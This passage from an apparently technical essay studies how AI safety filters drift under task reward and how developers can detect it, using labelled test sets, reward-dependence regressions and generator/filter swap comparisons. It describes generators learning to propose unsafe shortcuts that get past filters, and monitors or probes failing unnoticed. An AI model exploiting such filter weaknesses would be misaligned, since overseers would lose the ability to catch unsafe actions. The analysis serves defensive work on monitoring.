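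In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) hide parts of a model's reasoning and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They give more weight in the update to the parts that lower it most when hidden. On grade-school maths problems, this consistently beat giving every part equal weight across three models, and reversing the weights hurt performance.

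Zhang also lists six obstacles to credit assignment, including hidden state, steps that researchers can't replay and intermediate work that is hard to verify. The list doesn't include a reward that omits something the developer cares about, which is what makes a filter drift under task reward. As derived earlier, the counterfactual credit for accepting an output is $r(y)-v$, which is 1.0 for the shortcut when a rejection is a refusal. More precise credit assignment estimates this credit with less noise but doesn't change it.

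That noise can slow drift. Suppose an agent makes 50 independent proposals like those in the running example, and the episode's reward is the sum of their rewards. The credit for accepting one shortcut includes random variation from the other 49 proposals, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, while the true effect is 1.0. It takes about 12 accepted shortcuts for the average effect to reach twice its standard error, whereas one is enough to measure the effect with exact counterfactual credit.

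Reducing the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it does not speed up training with plain gradient steps of a fixed size. But it lets a developer use larger steps without making training unstable. Optimisers such as Adam can make this adjustment automatically, because they take smaller steps for weights whose gradients are noisy.

Counterfactual credit can also remove the protection a filter has when training observes a shortcut's reward only if the filter wrongly accepts it. Zhang's conditions for a reliable comparison involve restoring the same state and running both alternatives. For a rejected shortcut, that means running it in a copy of the environment and recording the 1.0 it would have earned. The rejection then gets a credit of −1.0, and training makes the filter less likely to reject the shortcut next time.

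Suppose the generator proposes 100 shortcuts during training and the filter accepts each with a probability of 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none gets through, in which case ordinary training provides no evidence that shortcuts earn more than useless answers. With counterfactual credit, all 100 rejections provide that evidence. Each rejection moves the filter toward accepting shortcuts, though only slightly while the pass probability is low.

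Zhang's definition of credit works with any reward, so the same precision can help a filter trained on a safety reward learn to reject shortcuts sooner.

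## Checking whether a filter has drifted

The filter needs checking under any training arrangement. Developers can run three complementary checks on checkpoints (saved copies of the weights): a fixed set of labelled outputs, a test of whether acceptance follows task reward, and a comparison that swaps old and new versions of the generator and the filter. As before, formulas and example numbers without a named source are derivations.

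### Why the rejection rate is not enough

The rejection rate is the easiest figure to track because it needs no labels. In the running example it starts at 23%. If it falls to 14% while harmless outputs still pass 95% of the time, any one of three changes could account for the whole drop.

| What changed | Shortcuts among proposals | Shortcuts that pass | Rejection rate | Proposals that are unsafe and executed |
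|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 20% | 5% | 23% | 1.0% |
| The generator proposes fewer shortcuts | 10% | 5% | 14% | 0.5% |
| The generator's shortcuts pass more often | 20% | 50% | 14% | 10% |
| The filter is laxer | 20% | 50% | 14% | 10% |

A safer generator halves the harm, while an evasive generator or a laxer filter increases it tenfold. The filter can also drift while its rejection rate stays steady, if it accepts more shortcuts and rejects more harmless outputs.

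Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note the same problem in deployed safety classifiers. Harm that a classifier lets through counts as passed traffic, so it doesn't show up in the block rate. They instead train two small probes on the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, one for false accepts and one for false rejects. They tested this by gradually adding ten new categories of attack to traffic screened by Llama Guard 3. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when attacks made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

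Such a monitor can give warning between labelled checks. But in that test the traffic changed while the classifier stayed frozen. Sandoval and Topcu refit the probes whenever they fine-tune the classifier, so the method suits a changing generator better than a changing filter.

### A fixed set of labelled outputs

In the first check, the developer runs every checkpoint of the filter on the same labelled outputs, which are kept out of training, and reports false accepts and false rejects separately. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the verdicts beyond sampling noise comes from the filter. The developer should collect unsafe outputs deliberately, since a natural sample may contain very few.

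Small changes in a low error rate take many examples to detect. Suppose the false accept rate rises from 1% to 2%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of unsafe outputs needed per checkpoint is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.01\times 0.99 + 0.02\times 0.98\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

This formula assumes a separate sample for each checkpoint. If both checkpoints judge the same fixed set, the developer can compare their verdicts on each output, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for comparing models on the same questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test for paired pass/fail results. The test counts only the outputs whose verdict changed and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. If the new filter repeats all the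 old false accepts and adds some, about 800 unsafe outputs are enough. If the two filters' errors are unrelated, the paired test still needs about 2,300.

A filter that makes no false accepts on the test set may still have a true false-accept rate above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a rule for surgical complications, often called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. A filter with no false accepts on 300 unsafe outputs could have a rate as high as about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 unsafe outputs with no false accepts.

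These sample sizes are correct only if the outputs are independent. If the developer writes ten paraphrases of each shortcut, and verdicts on paraphrases of the same shortcut have a correlation of 0.5, then 2,300 outputs carry as much information as about 420 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the reported standard error is half the true one, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate raises false alarms about a third of the time.

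The same method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to show how much difference noise alone produces. It also fixes equivalence bounds in advance, which matters because failing to detect a rise is not evidence that the rate stayed the same. For example, a developer might call a filter stable only if the data rule out a rise of one percentage point.

Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 20 checkpoints, the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 20, which raises the required sample size from about 2,300 to about 4,400.

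Recording the filter's scores as well as its verdicts can reveal drift sooner. If the log-odds of accepting an unsafe output rise from −6 to −5, the probability of accepting it rises only from 0.25% to 0.67%, so few verdicts change even though the average score rises by one point. A filter that reasons before its verdict may not have a usable score, but the developer can sample several verdicts per output and average them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging repeated predictions lets paired comparisons detect differences several times smaller than single predictions do.

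A fixed set cannot show that the generator has learned to get past the filter. A frozen filter gets the same score on that set at every checkpoint, even if the current generator proposes only shortcuts that the filter accepts. The set also stops being an independent check if the developer uses it to choose between checkpoints or thresholds.

### Whether acceptance follows task reward

The second check tests directly whether the filter's decisions depend on task reward. Among outputs that have the same safety label and are equally hard to judge, a safety filter should accept high-reward and low-reward outputs equally often. If acceptance rises with reward, task reward may have shaped the filter.

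The developer can most easily start with harmless outputs because they are plentiful. In the running example, if rejections are refusals, a filter trained on task reward ends up passing nearly all safe answers and 95% of useless ones. About 160 outputs of each kind are enough to detect that difference. For unsafe outputs, the developer needs examples that earn different rewards, such as commands that skip verification but complete the task, along with similar commands that skip verification and fail to complete it.

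Difficulty can create the same pattern in a filter that never saw task reward. An unsafe output that completes the task may look more competent, which makes it harder to recognise as unsafe. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem in research on whether language models prefer their own answers when they act as judges. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge often favoured that answer too. On average, judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference.

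The original filter provides a similar control. If an output is hard to judge, it was probably hard for the original filter too, so the developer can test the change between checkpoints instead of the new filter's verdicts alone. Let $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ be the log-odds of acceptance before and after training, and $h(y)$ a measure of difficulty, such as how often human reviewers disagree about output $y$. For safe and unsafe outputs separately, the developer fits

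$$z_{\text{new}}(y) - z_{\text{old}}(y) = a + b\,r(y) + k\,h(y)$$

and tests whether $b$ is above zero. For a filter fully trained on task reward with a KL penalty, the earlier formula predicts that $b$ equals $1/\beta$, or 2 when $\beta = 0.5$.

The difficulty term is still needed because training on safety labels may improve the filter most on obvious cases. If obviously unsafe outputs also tend to earn less reward, acceptance will fall most for low-reward outputs even when task reward has no effect on the filter. Familiar wording may also affect what the filter accepts. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether judges favour models from their own family. To account for familiarity, it records how probable each response is to the judge and checks whether the measured preference changes when the analysis includes that probability.

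This check misses a filter that has become more lenient toward all outputs. If training raises the log-odds of accepting every output by the same amount, $a$ rises and $b$ stays at zero, even though the false accept rate on the fixed set rises. A positive $b$ can also have a harmless cause if the safety label doesn't distinguish mild violations from severe ones. If the high-reward outputs labelled unsafe are mostly mild violations, a filter that has learned to weigh severity may accept more of them.

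### Swapping old and new generators and filters

The third check pairs both the old and new generators with both the old and new filters. For each of the four combinations, the developer measures what share of proposals are both unsafe and executed. If one model does both jobs, the developer can still run the comparison by using one checkpoint to write proposals and another to judge them.

The following rates are illustrative. The old generator proposes shortcuts 20% of the time and the new one 10%. Both filters pass 95% of harmless outputs, and the policy refuses whenever its filter rejects an output.

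| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 1.0% (passes 5% of shortcuts) | 3.0% (passes 15%) |
| New generator | 2.0% (passes 20%) | 6.0% (passes 60%) |

Replacing only the old filter with the new one triples the rate of executed unsafe outputs. Replacing only the generator doubles it, because the new generator proposes half as many shortcuts but each is four times as likely to pass. Multiplying the two effects gives a sixfold increase, which matches the rate when both are new. If that rate were 9% instead, the excess would suggest that the generator had learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the new filter.

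The comparison also shows that restoring the old filter would lower the rate from 6% to 2%, but not to the original 1%, because the generator has changed too. Over the same period the rejection rate falls from 23% to 8.5%, which could be mistaken for progress.

The difference between two filters' rates on the same generator depends only on outputs that one filter accepts and the other rejects, so only those outputs need labels to compare the filters. If the filters disagree on 3% of 10,000 outputs, 300 labels are enough to calculate the difference in that sample. Estimating the four rates themselves also requires labels for a random sample of the outputs that both filters accept.

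*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of this kind, using 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. It reports the two types of error separately. On maths, the same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers reliably accepted correct answers from nearly all generators. Weak generators often made visible mistakes, such as contradictions, while strong ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution.

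A developer who saw only the verifier's error rate rise could therefore think the filter had become laxer when in fact the generator had become stronger. Zhou and colleagues compared different models and studied judgments of correctness, so their figures don't predict how strongly further training would affect a safety filter.

The comparison relies on the reviewers' labels, so if the new generator's outputs mislead the reviewers too, the measured rates for that generator will be too low with either filter. In longer episodes, a filter's verdict affects what the generator does next. Re-judging old logs would miss that effect, so the developer has to run each combination in a test environment.

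### A guarantee about safe outputs only

Some filters have a statistical guarantee. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, May 2026) applies a filter to each token as a language model writes. The filter estimates $V_t$, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. It accepts the token if $V_t$ is at least a threshold $c$ and otherwise tries other tokens. In the experiments, if 40 candidates all failed, the system used the one with the highest estimate.

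The threshold bounds the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs. If $s(x)$ is the probability that the unfiltered model answers prompt $x$ safely, then

$$P(V_t < c \text{ at some step} \mid \text{safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-s(x)}{s(x)} \,\middle|\, \text{safe}\right]$$

For example, if the model answers each prompt safely 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 6.25% of safe responses. The proof tracks how much likelier the text so far is among unsafe responses than among safe ones. Among safe responses, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1, and Ville's inequality limits the fraction of them for which it ever becomes large.

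This theorem requires the true $V_t$, which nobody knows, so the filter uses a probe that estimates it from the model's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold on a calibration set of safe responses. They record the lowest estimate in each response and choose a threshold that would disturb at most a chosen share, $\alpha$, of safe responses, with a small correction for sample size. This limit holds for future safe responses even if the probe is poor, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that the order of the responses carries no information.

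The guarantee does not limit false accepts. On the HH-RLHF dataset, 84% of the model's responses were harmless without the filter and 83% were harmless with $\alpha$ at 5% and 40 candidate tokens, so the filter brought no measurable gain. The harmless share reached 93.5% with $\alpha$ at 45%, which allows the filter to disturb almost half of all safe responses.

Further training of the underlying model undermines both results. The first theorem defines $V_t$ by how the original model would continue, so the old values do not describe the new model. The calibration responses also come from the old model, so they may not be exchangeable with the new model's safe responses. The share of safe responses that the filter disturbs can then exceed $\alpha$.

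The probe may stop working too, because training changes the hidden states it reads. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested toxicity classifiers that read a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text). When they added random noise to the embeddings, performance fell from good to chance, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence would have given little warning. But the noise was simulated, not the result of further training. It was also probably larger than described, because the formula given for one type of noise would turn an embedding by about 30 degrees, not the stated 1 degree.

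Recalibrating on safe responses from the new model restores the limit on how often the filter disturbs safe responses, but it does not repair the probe. If the probe can no longer tell safe responses from unsafe ones and the developer recalibrates with $\alpha$ at 5%, the filter will intervene in at most about 5% of safe responses, but also in at most about 5% of unsafe ones. The developer therefore has to measure false accepts on labelled unsafe responses from the new model, and retrain the probe if they have risen.
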